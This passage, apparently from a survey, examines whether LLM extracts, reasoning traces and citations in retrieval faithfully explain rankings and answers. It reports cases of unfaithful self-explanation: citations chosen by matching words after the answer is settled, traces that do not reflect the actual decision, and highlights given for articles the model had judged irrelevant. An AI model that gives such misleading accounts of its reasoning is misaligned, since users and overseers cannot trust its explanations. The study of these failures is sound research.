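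The choice of examples had a clearer effect. GPT-4o-mini's precision on the difficult 2009 articles rose to 0.34 when the examples came from queries where only a small share of each article was relevant, and fell to 0.16 when they came from queries where a large share was relevant. The model seems to learn from the examples how much to highlight.

Over-highlighting matters less in passage retrieval than these scores suggest. On average, INEX assessors highlighted nearly all of a relevant paragraph, so a model that highlights the whole paragraph would usually match their selection. Over-highlighting matters more when a system returns long documents or when a reader needs to check a single date.

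### Highlights and judgments of relevance

In the whole-article test described earlier, which used a separate prompt without examples, Llama rejected only about 30% of the irrelevant articles that search systems had ranked in the top 100. For 2009, it rejected 42% of the irrelevant articles ranked 400 to 500 and 48% of those ranked 700 to 800, both below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Llama may have accepted irrelevant articles because they shared words with the query. To test this, Saha and colleagues took the irrelevant articles from the top 100 and compared Llama's probability of relevance with the BM25 score. The rank correlation was only 0.26 for 2009 and 0.28 for 2010, and they conclude that shared words were not strongly associated with the errors. This test could miss a larger effect, because most articles that rank so highly probably share many words with the query, and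 correlations within such a similar group tend to be weak. Shared words might still explain why Llama made errors on the group as a whole.

GPT-4.1-mini made the opposite error and rejected 39% of the relevant 2009 articles. Yet when asked to highlight the relevant text in the same collection, it replied that there was none in only 0.4% to 7% of cases, depending on the examples. It therefore highlighted "relevant" text in at least 32% of the articles despite calling them irrelevant under the other prompt. The highlighting prompt presupposes that the article contains something relevant, and the model usually answers as if it does.

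Such an extract cannot be the model's reason for its judgment. The scores in this study measure whether a model and an assessor pick the same text. To find out whether that text was the model's reason, a researcher would have to delete it from the article and ask the model to judge the article again.

### Prompted extracts compared with attention and gradients

Researchers have run this kind of test on text classification. Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, compared extracts that models gave when prompted with words selected by attention or gradients. They used three tasks in which annotators had marked the important words:

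- In e-SNLI, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.
- In FEVER, it decides whether a piece of evidence supports or refutes a claim.
- In MedicalBios, it identifies a person's medical occupation from a short biography.

One e-SNLI example pairs "Five children playing soccer chase after a ball" with "There are ten children playing". Annotators marked "five" and "ten", which contradict each other. Llama-3 8B chose "children" and "playing", the words the two sentences share.

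Fayyaz and colleagues asked each model for as many words as the annotators had marked, and took the same number of words from the attention and gradient scores. To test faithfulness, they masked the chosen words and counted how often the model's answer changed. At first, this test revealed almost nothing on e-SNLI. The three small open models were right on only 31% to 38% of the sentence pairs, about the rate of chance guessing, and the two Llama models mostly gave the same label. For Llama-2 and Mistral, even masking every word changed no answers. Fayyaz and colleagues therefore trained the models on each task and repeated the tests. The table gives the results for the trained Llama-3 8B.

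| Source of the words | F1 with annotators: e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios | Answers changed by masking: e-SNLI | FEVER | MedicalBios |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted extract | 30.0 | 32.6 | 59.8 | 22.3% | 11.3% | 16.1% |
| Attention | 28.6 | 34.8 | 29.6 | 29.7% | 11.3% | 10.7% |
| Gradient × input | 49.2 | 36.3 | 46.7 | 46.0% | 14.0% | 18.8% |
| Random words | 26.5 | 33.9 | 22.0 | 28.3% | 8.7% | 0.9% |
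| Annotators | – | – | – | 51.0% | 18.0% | 22.3% |

After training, a gradient method changed more answers than prompted extracts did for every model and task. Attention did not do so consistently. On FEVER, both attention and prompted extracts matched the annotators' choices about as well as random words did, so an F1 of 33 can be close to chance when annotators mark a large share of the text.

Two problems put prompted extracts at a disadvantage in this test. The training taught the models to give correct labels but not to explain them, and Llama-3's agreement with annotators on e-SNLI fell from 43 to 30 during this training. Models also sometimes listed the wrong number of words, or words that were not in the text. If this left fewer words to mask, it could explain why masking prompted extracts changed fewer answers on e-SNLI than masking random words did. Model size also matters. GPT-4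 Turbo's prompted extracts agreed with annotators better than any method did for the small models, with F1 scores of 52.5, 43.2 and 60.8.

Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, reached a more favorable conclusion about prompted extracts. They tested four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, without extra training. How well the extracts agreed with those of human annotators depended strongly on the task. On short movie reviews, where a word like "excellent" is enough to decide the label, Cohen's κ was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. On news articles about forced labor, which average 945 tokens, it was 0.21 to 0.48 for excessive overtime but only 0.12 to 0.17 for abuse of vulnerability, which articles tend to describe less directly. On climate claims paired with statements from Wikipedia,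 it was 0.12 to 0.24, though the annotators themselves agreed only moderately there, with a κ of 0.36.

For the reviews and news articles, Brandl and Eberle also measured faithfulness by masking more and more of the text and recording how far the probability of the correct answer fell relative to the alternative. Masking the prompted extracts produced the steepest drop, especially over the first 5% to 10% of tokens. The extracts were at least as influential as the annotators' choices and more influential than the tokens that gradient methods ranked highest, which were often formatting tokens such as the marker that opens the prompt.

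The order of masking explains part of this result. An extract is an unranked set of words, so Brandl and Eberle ranked the words by testing their effect, masking first those that lowered the probability most. The gradient methods had to rank the words in advance. When Brandl and Eberle masked the extracts in random order, the drop was much smaller. The comparison between models and annotators is fairer because they treated both sets of words the same way.

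The two studies also differ in that Brandl and Eberle included only texts the model had classified correctly, while Fayyaz and colleagues included every text and trained the models to make the test informative. Prompted extracts should do better when only correct answers count, because a model that is guessing has no good reason to highlight. But accuracy doesn't fully explain the difference in results. On MedicalBios, which the models handled well before any training, masking Llama-3's prompted extracts changed 37% of answers, compared with 29% for the better gradient method. For Mistral and Llama-2, the gradient methods were well ahead even on MedicalBios.

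Some of this should carry over to retrieval, because judging whether a passage is relevant is a classification task. Researchers can mask an extract and ask for the judgment again or, for a ranking, measure how far the passage moves. FEVER and the climate claims are the closest tasks to retrieval, since both compare a short statement with text from Wikipedia, and prompted extracts agreed poorly with annotators' choices on both. Retrieval is complicated by the fact that relevance depends on the match between the passage and the question. If the model rates the Paris passage by its subject, masking "first visitors" might change the judgment while masking "1889" might not, even though the date is the evidence a reader needs.

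### An objection to masking tests

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing faithfulness tests are unsuitable for explanations that models write about their own decisions. A model may answer the same prompt differently on two runs, so if its answer changes after words are masked, the change could be due to chance. Models also react to trivial edits such as a missing comma, so the edit itself, rather than the lost meaning, could have changed the answer. A model may also fall back on parametric memory when words are missing, or refuse to answer because the masked text looks strange.

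Controls can deal with much of this. Researchers can measure the probability of a fixed answer, as in the ablation tests described earlier, so that the result doesn't depend on which answer the model produces in a particular run. They can also mask random words to see how much of the change comes from masking itself. In the table above, masking random words changed 28% of the e-SNLI answers, so the 30% for attention is hardly evidence of an effect. On MedicalBios, masking random words changed only 1%, so the 16% for prompted extracts is a clear effect.

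Madsen, Chandar and Reddy (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, designed a test that also addresses the strangeness of masked text:

1. The model classifies a text and lists the words without which nobody could classify it.
2. A program replaces those words with "[REDACTED]".
3. In a new session, the model classifies the redacted text. The prompt explains the redactions and allows the answer "unknown".

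The explanation passes if the model can no longer classify the text. The test uses a new session because the model might otherwise just follow what it had said before. In a second version, the model redacted the text itself, so that the result was text it would naturally write. The two versions gave similar results, which suggests that the masks were not distorting the test. Madsen and colleagues also varied the wording of the prompts for one model, Llama 2 70B, and found that it made little difference.

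The explanations were not reliably faithful. Llama 2 70B's lists of important words regularly passed the faithfulness test on an entailment task and on simple artificial stories, but not on movie reviews, where Mistral 7B did far better than the other models. A good result on one task is therefore weak evidence about another task or model.

The argument from parametric memory partly supports masking tests. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that if a model attributes its answer to certain words but gives the same answer without them, this can be evidence that the explanation is unfaithful. But the explanation may still be faithful. With two copies of the Paris passage in the prompt, as in the earlier example, a model could take the date from one copy and, when that copy is masked, find it in the other. Changing the date in both copies would be a better test than masking it, and would keep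 the text natural.

A different approach is to test whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who may have heart disease, and asked for a yes-or-no answer and an explanation. Five other models then predicted the first model's answer to a similar case from the same dataset, which differed in at most two features. They predicted once without the explanation and once with it. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are the shares of correct predictions without and with the explanation, the score is

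$$\text{normalized gain} = \frac{a_1 - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

The gain is the fraction of errors that an explanation removes, so an explanation that raises accuracy from 80% to 85% has a gain of 0.25. Gains for the 18 models ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. This measure doesn't mask any text, so the objection that masking makes text unnatural doesn't apply.

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that a model's explanation is unlikely to reflect genuine introspection, because the model has no access to the process behind its answer. However, Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanations were more useful for prediction than those other models wrote for the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that models have some knowledge of how they decide.

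The explanations were still misleading in 5% to 15% of cases, meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

Mayne and colleagues tested free-text explanations of yes-or-no decisions about data from tables, so their figures don't apply directly to extracts, but the same method would work for passages. A predictor could see the extract that a re-ranker gave for the Paris passage and guess how the re-ranker would rank a version that gives the date construction began instead of the date the tower opened. If seeing the extract didn't make such guesses more accurate, a user would learn little from it about how the re-ranker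 judges relevance, even if it closely matched the annotators' highlights.

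## Reasoning that models write before they rank

A reasoning re-ranker reads the question and one or more passages, writes a reasoning trace, and then scores or orders the passages. The trace can explain how a passage bears on the question as well as repeat what it states, which is all an extract can do. *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026) lists three ways to make a re-ranker reason: prompting it, training it on a stronger model's reasoning, or using reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to good rankings.

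By 2023, Ferraretto and colleagues had already trained a re-ranker, ExaRanker, on explanations written by GPT-3.5. It learned to output a relevance label followed by an explanation. Because the label came first, ExaRanker could skip the explanation when ranking.

### Two reasoning re-rankers

Rank1, from 2025, is pointwise. It writes a trace about one passage and ends with "true" or "false". Its score compares the values $z$ that the model assigns to those two words just before it writes one of them:

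$$R = \frac{e^{z_{\text{true}}}}{e^{z_{\text{true}}} + e^{z_{\text{false}}}}$$

Liu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonRank*, trained a listwise re-ranker. ReasonRank reads 20 passages at a time, writes a single trace about them and lists their identifiers in order. Most of its training examples came from DeepSeek-R1, a large open reasoning model:

1. DeepSeek-R1 read a question with its accepted answer or solution and picked out the relevant passages. For web searches, Liu and colleagues used existing labels instead.
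2. It then ranked up to 20 passages without seeing the answer, writing a trace first.
3. Liu and colleagues discarded examples in which this order scored an nDCG@10 below 0.4 against the labels from the first step. About 13,500 examples remained.
4. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters to imitate the traces and orders, and then used reinforcement learning.

ReasonRank's reward was nDCG@10 plus 0.2 times Recall@10 plus 0.1 times a measure of similarity to DeepSeek-R1's order. Recall matters because ReasonRank uses the same overlapping windows as RankGPT, and only the top ten passages of each window move on to the next. Placing two relevant passages at ranks 1 and 11 gives a higher nDCG@10 (0.61) than placing them at ranks 9 and 10 (0.36), even though the passage at rank 11 drops out. The reward depends on whether a reasoning trace is present, but not on its content.

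In one sample, a user asks whether the line on the ground at Greenwich still marks zero degrees, given that its tectonic plate is moving. The 7-billion-parameter ReasonRank writes that one passage gives the line's current longitude and an offset of 102 meters, and ranks that passage first. It writes that another passage, titled "Why the Greenwich meridian moved", "likely explains the reasons for the shift", which could be based on the title alone. The model's reasoning doesn't mention four of the 20 passages, but one of those four ranks above two passages that it discusses.

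### Ranking with and without a trace

In *Don't "Overthink" Passage Reranking*, Jedidi, Chuang and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of each Qwen2.5 model on Rank1's 386,000 examples, one with DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces and one with only the verdicts. They also switched off reasoning in the models trained on traces by filling in the trace with "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." The table gives average nDCG@10 on five TREC collections of web searches and on BRIGHT.

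| Model size and test | Trained without traces | Trained with traces | Trained with traces, then switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, web search | 61.3 | 55.9 | 56.7 |
| 1.5 billion, BRIGHT | 19.0 | 15.6 | 11.6 |
| 3 billion, web search | 61.5 | 57.8 | 58.3 |
| 3 billion, BRIGHT | 24.6 | 23.6 | 23.4 |
| 7 billion, web search | 62.4 | 57.4 | 58.8 |
| 7 billion, BRIGHT | 31.0 | 27.8 | 30.8 |

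Training without traces gave the best result in every row. The largest model ranked better with its reasoning switched off, even though it had been trained to reason. Traces helped on a few parts of BRIGHT, including competition math problems, where the reasoning models led at all three sizes.

Jedidi and colleagues think reasoning pushes the scores to extremes. For the query "how to help a jammed finger", one passage mainly compares jammed and broken fingers but mentions a splint. The reasoning model wrote that the passage was "somewhat relevant", answered "true" and gave it a score of 0.999. The model trained without reasoning traces gave it 0.374. If every passable result scores nearly 1, the re-ranker can't put the best ones first. Averaging the scores from eight traces per passage raised the 7-billion-parameter model's BRIGHT score from 27.8 to 30.7, but the model has to generate eight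 times as much text.

Larger models have the same problem. *Beyond Polarization* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven Qwen models with up to 32 billion parameters on three benchmarks. Models trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces did worse than those trained without them in 20 of 21 comparisons. The researchers tried rewarding correct verdicts, adding grades from 0 to 4, and passing the finished trace to a separate scoring model. These changes usually helped the reasoning models, but models trained on the same kind of labels without traces still ranked better.

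Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B to write its verdict both before and after the trace. The two verdicts always matched, but ranking by the first verdict's scores gave an nDCG@10 of 72.7 on the 2019 TREC collection, compared with 68.2 for the second. They argue that written text is too coarse to carry small differences in relevance. But the passage is still in the prompt, so the model could use it again for the second verdict. Perhaps a trace that supports "true" makes "true" almost certain to follow. Either way, the result supports putting the label first, as ExaRanker does.

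Traces have done better in listwise re-ranking. Liu and colleagues trained a version of the smaller ReasonRank that outputs only the order. After imitation training, the two versions scored nearly the same on BRIGHT, 33.2 with traces and 33.0 without. Reinforcement learning widened the gap, to 35.7 with traces and 33.6 without. The training questions mattered more, since training only on web searches lowered the score by 5.7 points. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval for Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval*, warn that ReasonRank's training data may overlap with BRIGHT, but any overlap should help both versions.

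A re-ranker can also learn from ReasonRank's training examples without writing out its reasoning. Li and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter version of QRRanker, which ranks by attention from the question, on those examples without the reasoning traces. It beat the 32-billion-parameter ReasonRank on average on BRIGHT.

In ordinary search, models that write reasoning traces have a smaller advantage or none. The smaller ReasonRank averaged 54.4 on seven BEIR datasets, and RankZephyr, a listwise re-ranker of the same size that writes no traces, averaged 54.1. In *Does Reasoning Make Search More Fair?*, Samuel, Van Durme and Yang (2026) found that RankZephyr scored higher on Wikipedia searches, 0.760 to 0.712, when both models reordered BM25 results. The two models also differ in their training, so neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning.

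Much of a listwise trace may be about the question rather than the passages. *QReason* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the traces that ReasonRank wrote for the same question in different windows of passages. The traces were over 90% similar on average, measured by comparing vectors that represent their meaning. This probably overstates the repetition, because any two texts about the same question will be fairly similar by this measure.

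Zhang and colleagues then trained a rewriter that is given only the question and reasons about what a relevant passage would contain. It writes this text once, and a re-ranker that doesn't reason receives it with every window. On BRIGHT, the text raised Qwen2.5-32B's score from 32.8 to 35.2 and Qwen3-30B's from 34.5 to 35.5, while the larger ReasonRank model scored 36.5. Rewrites by GPT-4 raised the first model's score by only 0.2 and lowered the second's by 2.6. Reasoning about the question alone therefore seems to provide much of the benefit, although the rewriter needs suitable training.

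### Attention from the trace to the passages

A reasoning trace that describes the evidence should help locate it. The HotpotQA question about the Mother Love Bone member who died before the release of "Apple" doesn't name Andrew Wood, so it may direct little attention to the paragraph that links Wood to Malfunkshun, whereas a trace that names him could direct more. Yan and colleagues built their re-ranker, Re3Rank, on this idea.

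Re3Rank uses two copies of the same model. The generator reads the passages and the question and writes a trace of up to 1,024 tokens. The scorer reads the same input followed by the trace, and scores each passage by the attention it receives from the trace. As in QRRanker, the score is the passage's attention mass $m_i$ averaged over the selected heads $H$, but with the trace positions $U$ in place of the question positions:

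$$r_i = \frac{1}{|H|} \sum_{h \in H} m_i^{(h)}(U)$$

Yan and colleagues trained both copies on 38,000 questions to score gold passages above the others. Normally, the ranking error can't be used to adjust the generator, because choosing a word is an all-or-nothing step. So they gave the scorer the chosen word, but calculated the correction as if the generator had output a blend of all the words it might have chosen. Training the scorer alone raised average Recall@3 by 4.6 points, and training the generator as well added only 0.35.

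The table gives nDCG@10 on the nine benchmarks. Every re-ranker reordered the same 50 passages per question.

| Benchmark | First search | QRRanker, 4 billion | ReasonRank, 32 billion | Re3Rank, 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 89.4 | 96.6 | 95.8 | 98.0 |
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 91.4 | 98.9 | 97.1 | 99.5 |
| MuSiQue | 76.4 | 88.8 | 77.5 | 90.7 |
| Natural Questions | 81.5 | 79.3 | 84.2 | 84.8 |
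| PopQA | 79.7 | 81.8 | 81.9 | 83.3 |
| NarrativeQA | 52.9 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 67.0 |
| DetectiveQA | 29.7 | 34.4 | 34.3 | 37.1 |
| LoCoMo | 55.1 | 88.6 | 88.6 | 89.0 |
| LongMemEval-S | 76.5 | 87.7 | 86.8 | 90.8 |
| Average | 70.3 | 79.1 | 78.3 | 82.2 |

Re3Rank beats QRRanker, the strongest of the 11 baselines, by 3.11 points on average. The lead falls to about 2.1 points without NarrativeQA, where GPT-5.4, rather than people, chose the gold passages. The same procedure was used to label 12,000 of Re3Rank's training questions. Training also explains part of the lead. When Yan and colleagues trained a model to rank by attention from the question, using the same ranking objective as for Re3Rank, it averaged 80.3, so the trace accounts for the remaining 1.9 points.

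Frontier models that write out their rankings still score higher than Re3Rank, but they are slower. GPT-6.1-sol averaged 84.9 and GPT-6-luna 83.6, taking about 5 to 11 seconds per question, compared with 0.8 for Re3Rank.

### Replacing the trace

To find out what the trace contributes, Yan and colleagues kept the trained scorer fixed and replaced the trace with other text. They repeated short texts to match the length of the original trace, which averaged 881 tokens. GPT-6-luna extracted the summary, keywords and answer from each trace.

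| Text in place of the trace | Average Recall@3 |
|---|---|
| Original trace | 76.7 |
| Summary of the evidence, repeated | 75.9 |
| Question, repeated | 75.6 |
| Excerpts that the trace copied from passages, repeated | 75.4 |
| Keywords, repeated | 75.2 |
| Answer, repeated | 74.6 |
| "Let me look through the retrieved chunks", repeated | 74.5 |
| Trace written for another question | 70.8 |

Without a trace, attention from the question in its usual position scored 72.2. The original trace adds 4.5 points, but putting the question where the trace would normally go accounts for 3.1 of them. The reasoning adds only 1.1 points over the repeated question.

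Even the sentence about retrieved chunks works fairly well, though its words give the scorer no information. The vectors of its tokens still contain information from the question and passages before it, and the scorer learned in training to use those vectors to direct attention to relevant passages, almost regardless of the words in those positions. A high attention score therefore doesn't mean that the words of the trace led the scorer to the passage.

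The repeated question may be too strong a comparison, because it benefits from a scorer that learned from traces. The model trained from the start to use the question reached a Recall@3 of 74.1, 2.7 points below Re3Rank. The trace probably contributes between 1.1 and 2.7 points.

The useful content of the trace seems to be mainly the names that the question leaves out. Yan and colleagues had GPT-6-luna identify the people, places and other entities needed for the answer. Adding to the question just the ones that the trace mentioned gave a Recall@3 of 77.8 with only 20 tokens, which is better than adding the whole trace. The same number of other entities from the trace gave only 75.0. This shortcut wouldn't work in practice, because GPT-6-luna had seen the answer and the gold passages when it identified the entities. Deleting every copied excerpt from the trace lowered Recall@3 by only 0.04,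 although a reader looking for the evidence would probably turn to those excerpts first.

### Whether the trace explains the ranking

A direct test of faithfulness would be to edit a trace and let the re-ranker continue from there. If the trace includes the replica tower as a reason to rank the Las Vegas passage low, deleting that reason should move the passage up. Liu and colleagues did not run such a test on ReasonRank, and Jedidi and colleagues removed whole traces instead of changing individual reasons. Yan and colleagues changed the text, but Re3Rank ranks passages by attention, so their test doesn't show whether a written ranking follows from the reasons given for it. These studies therefore provide indirect evidence about written rankings.

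When Jedidi and colleagues switched off the model's reasoning, the score of the jammed-finger passage fell from 0.999 to 0.810. This shows that the reasoning trace influenced the score, but not which of its statements mattered.

In the two-verdict experiment in *Beyond Polarization*, the model wrote its first verdict before the trace, so the trace could only justify a decision already made. The second verdict never differed from the first, but the model had been trained to give a label in both places and may have learned to repeat itself. Re-rankers that reason first could behave differently.

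Long traces can also give a false impression of careful deliberation. In a ReasonRank sample about finding the longest increasing path in a grid, the model generates a complete order and then repeatedly revisits it. The trace describes the top passage as exactly the right problem, then as a different problem, then as exactly right again. The final order is the same as the first. *Stop Overthinking* (2026) reports that Rank-K, another listwise re-ranker, also kept returning to settled decisions without finding new evidence.

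Training can make traces less informative to people, since neither ReasonRank's reward nor Re3Rank's checks whether the reasoning is true. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their traces may not be readable and that they haven't checked the traces for correctness. An untrained scorer reached a Recall@3 of 71.7 with traces from an untrained generator, but only 68.0 with traces from the trained one. The trained generator may have learned to write traces that suit its own scorer.

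A trace can help find evidence without being a faithful explanation. Kim and colleagues trained a re-ranker to write its plan as separate steps, then used the most promising step to search for passages that the first search had missed. The steps only have to describe the missing evidence well enough for a search to find it. Their system averaged 24.7 on BRIGHT, compared with 21.2 for the best of the other re-rankers not trained on reasoning-heavy data.

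## Citations that models put in their answers

Most systems prompt the model to include citations. The prompt usually contains numbered passages, a few examples, and an instruction to put the number of the supporting passage in square brackets after each statement. The ALCE benchmark, which Gao, Yen and colleagues introduced in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations* (2023), made this format standard.

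Nearly all routine evaluation checks whether the cited passage supports the statement, not whether the model used the passage.

### Checking support with an entailment model

ALCE uses an entailment model to estimate whether a sentence follows from the passages it cites. The standard model for this check is TRUE, which *Learning Fine-Grained Grounded Citations for Attributed Large Language Models* (2024) describes as an 11-billion-parameter model trained on several entailment datasets.

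ALCE computes two scores. Citation recall is the share of sentences that follow from all their cited passages together. Citation precision is the share of citations that contribute to that support. *The Attribution-Compression Frontier in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mody, 2026) gives the exact rule for precision. A citation counts only if the cited passages together entail the sentence, and either this passage entails it alone or the remaining passages together do not entail it.

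If a model writes "The Eiffel Tower in Paris opened to the public in May 1889" and cites both the Paris and the Las Vegas passages, recall is 1 because the two passages together entail the sentence. The Paris passage entails it alone, so that citation counts toward precision. The Las Vegas citation doesn't count, because that passage isn't enough alone and the sentence still follows without it. Precision is therefore 0.5. A sentence stating that a member of Mother Love Bone had played in Malfunkshun may need two passages, one for each band. Both citations then count, because neither passage entails the sentence without the other.

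The ALCE paper compared these automatic scores with human labels. The entailment model's output matched the human labels on 85.1% of recall judgments and 77.6% of precision judgments. When the model flagged a citation as irrelevant, people agreed only 66.1% of the time, mainly because the model can't detect when a passage supports part of a sentence.

Entailment models also give logically inconsistent results. Mody found cases where the model classified a sentence as entailed by a single cited passage but not by the full set of cited passages, although adding passages can't stop a sentence from following from one of them. Cutting the combined text at 512 tokens may have caused some of these cases. An earlier version of the scoring code gave credit in such cases. Correcting it changed the scores for 98 of 944 questions and lowered average precision from 0.56 to 0.51.

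### Agreement with human labels across datasets

Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, tested eight automatic checkers on datasets where people had judged whether the cited evidence supported each statement. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a checker scores a randomly chosen supported statement higher than a randomly chosen unsupported one. For example, if a checker gives two supported statements 0.9 and 0.6 and two unsupported ones 0.7 and 0.2, it correctly orders three of the four pairs of one supported and one unsupported statement, so its AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 on average.

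The table shows four of the checkers. BERTScore compares the word vectors of the two texts, and MiniCheck is a model built to check statements against documents.

| Dataset | Shared words | BERTScore | Entailment model | MiniCheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA (short claims) | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| LFQA (long answers) | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
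| ExpertQA | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| HAGRID (long answers, short evidence) | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.79 |

The entailment model was the best of the eight checkers on AttributedQA but little better than guessing on LFQA, where even counting shared words worked well. Doubling the amount of text it could read made no difference. The failure is partly specific to this model, since another entailment model, trained on FEVER, reached 0.72 on LFQA. The original model did well on HAGRID, which also has long answers, so answer length doesn't explain the failure. The cause may be long evidence, since LFQA's evidence passages run to about 320 words, while HAGRID's are short quotations.

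Performance on other datasets was a poor guide to which checker to use. When Ding and colleagues picked the checker with the best average on three datasets and applied it to the fourth, its AUROC was on average 0.17 below the best available. MiniCheck was the safest single checker to use on every dataset, with an average shortfall of 0.04.

Prompting a large language model to judge support was more stable but cost about 100 times as much. Claude Opus 4.8 scored between 0.73 and 0.92 on the first four datasets in the table, though it returned no usable score for 15% of the items. In a separate test on 160 items, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed closely with each other (κ = 0.83) but only moderately with people (κ of about 0.47). Agreement between two language models is therefore weak evidence that either is right. Checking their judgments requires human labels from the same collection, as it does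 for relevance grades.

### Citations to summaries

A check can also judge a citation correctly, but against text other than the retrieved passage. Some systems save computation by compressing the retrieved passages before the model reads them. If the compressor writes a summary, the model cites the summary.

Mody measured the effect on 944 questions from ASQA, a dataset of ambiguous factual questions, with Qwen2.5-7B writing the answers. A summarizer modeled on an earlier system, RECOMP, reduced the passages to about 8% of their length. Citation precision was 0.86 when the entailment model compared the answers with the summaries, but 0.12 when a program first traced the summaries back to sentences in the original passages. In one case, Qwen wrote that Virginia has 34 state parks and cited document 1, a summary that contained the same number but no link to a source that a reader could open.

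The size of the gap depends partly on how the program traced the summaries. For each piece of summary, it took the ten source sentences that shared the most words with it and kept any that entailed the piece on their own. It would therefore usually find no source for a summary sentence that combined two source sentences. On average, it found a source for only 41% of the pieces. Rescoring 100 of the questions with TRUE gave a similar gap, 0.78 to 0.13, but no one checked the results by hand, so the actual rate of unsupported citations is unknown.

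Systems can avoid the problem by selecting whole sentences, because each sentence keeps its source. When this cut the passages to about a quarter of their original length, precision was 0.49 by either measure, close to the 0.51 for full passages, but the share of expected short answers that appeared in the output fell from 0.34 to 0.26.

### Evidence that written citations miss

Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure in LLMs*, avoided automatic checkers by using questions whose evidence is already known. They also scored citations only for correct answers, because no passage can support a wrong one. In their example, someone asks when a coup took place in the capital of the DR Congo. One document names Kinshasa as the capital, and another reports a coup in Kinshasa on 28 March 2004. If a model gives the right date but doesn't cite the document about the capital, its citations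 are incomplete.

Their benchmark, CiteControl, combines four datasets with about 20 documents per question:

- In SQuAD, the answer is a phrase from one paragraph.
- In BoolQ, the answer is "yes" or "no" and depends on one paragraph.
- In MuSiQue, the answer requires a chain of two to four paragraphs.
- In NeoQA, which consists of invented news articles, the answer requires either a two-step chain or the time between two events.

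The score is the percentage of required documents that appear among the model's first n + 1 citations, where n is the number of required documents. Models with at least 3 billion parameters scored above 95 on SQuAD and BoolQ. On the other two datasets, even Qwen3-32B reached only 73.8 and 74.6. Llama-3.2 1B scored between 10 and 41 across the four datasets, although it had answered the questions correctly.

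In the chains, models usually cited the document that contained the answer and more often missed the documents leading up to it. The missed documents' low word overlap with the answer can't fully explain these omissions, because models cited the BoolQ paragraphs almost perfectly even though "yes" and "no" rarely appear in them. Most models also cited more completely on NeoQA's questions about time spans, where neither article contains the answer, than on its chains. Buchmann and Gurevych suggest that a document containing the answer's exact words biases the model toward citing only that document.

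They then combined written citations with scores from attention and from search in a weighted sum, learning the weights separately for each model and dataset. The attention methods, including QRHeads and AT2, measured attention from the answer to each document. The search methods, BM25 and a dense retriever called Dragon, used both the question and the answer.

| Source of the citations | Llama-3.1 8B: MuSiQue | NeoQA | Qwen3-8B: MuSiQue | NeoQA |
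|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the model | 54.3 | 63.7 | 68.8 | 72.0 |
| QRHeads | 71.1 | 78.1 | 68.5 | 55.1 |
| AT2 | 72.7 | 55.6 | 70.7 | 56.0 |
| Dragon | 71.8 | 68.1 | 72.4 | 70.3 |
| Written and attention | 76.8 | 79.7 | 80.0 | 76.7 |
| Written and search | 77.2 | 86.6 | 81.1 | 83.9 |
| All combined | 80.9 | 86.3 | 82.5 | 82.2 |

Combining the methods helped because they miss different documents. Attention from the answer was best at finding the document that contains the answer, while Dragon could use the question to find earlier documents in the chain. Attention was less reliable when the answer was a single word. With every head weighted equally, it scored only 29.0 for Qwen3-8B on BoolQ, where the answer is just "yes" or "no".

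The learned combination carried over less well to questions about scientific papers and summaries of government reports. For Llama-3.1 8B, automatic checkers found support for 47% of statements with written citations, 72% with QRHeads and 70% with everything combined. This comparison may be unfair to written citations, because the model could cite just one passage while each attention or search method always supplied two.

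### Citations that follow matching words

Wallat and colleagues tested whether Command-R+ chooses citations by matching words, as it might if it added them after deciding on an answer. They took a short phrase for which the model had cited a source, added it to a passage that did not support the claim, and asked the question again. If the model cited the altered passage for the same phrase, they counted it as post-rationalization.

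For example, Command-R+ correctly answered that Carl Weathers played Apollo Creed in the Rocky films, citing two passages. The researchers then added "Carl Weathers" to the end of a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address. In its new answer, Command-R+ cited the Nixon passage along with the original two.

The result depended on which passage received the phrase. Command-R+ cited the altered passage in 12% of cases when that passage came from an unrelated search, 57% when the model had judged it relevant but not cited it, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else. These figures exclude the 30% to 37% of cases in which the original phrase did not recur in the new answer.

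Some altered passages might have contained enough information to justify the citation, so Wallat and colleagues gave the model only the altered passage. The model produced the phrase in 14% to 21% of cases, compared with 30% to 43% when it had only passages it had originally cited. Most altered passages therefore probably didn't contain the claim.

The experiment shows that a model can cite a passage because of a few matching words, but not that 57% of ordinary citations are unfaithful. In the Carl Weathers example, the prompt still contained the passages that supported the answer, and the model still cited them, so the answer may well have come from them.

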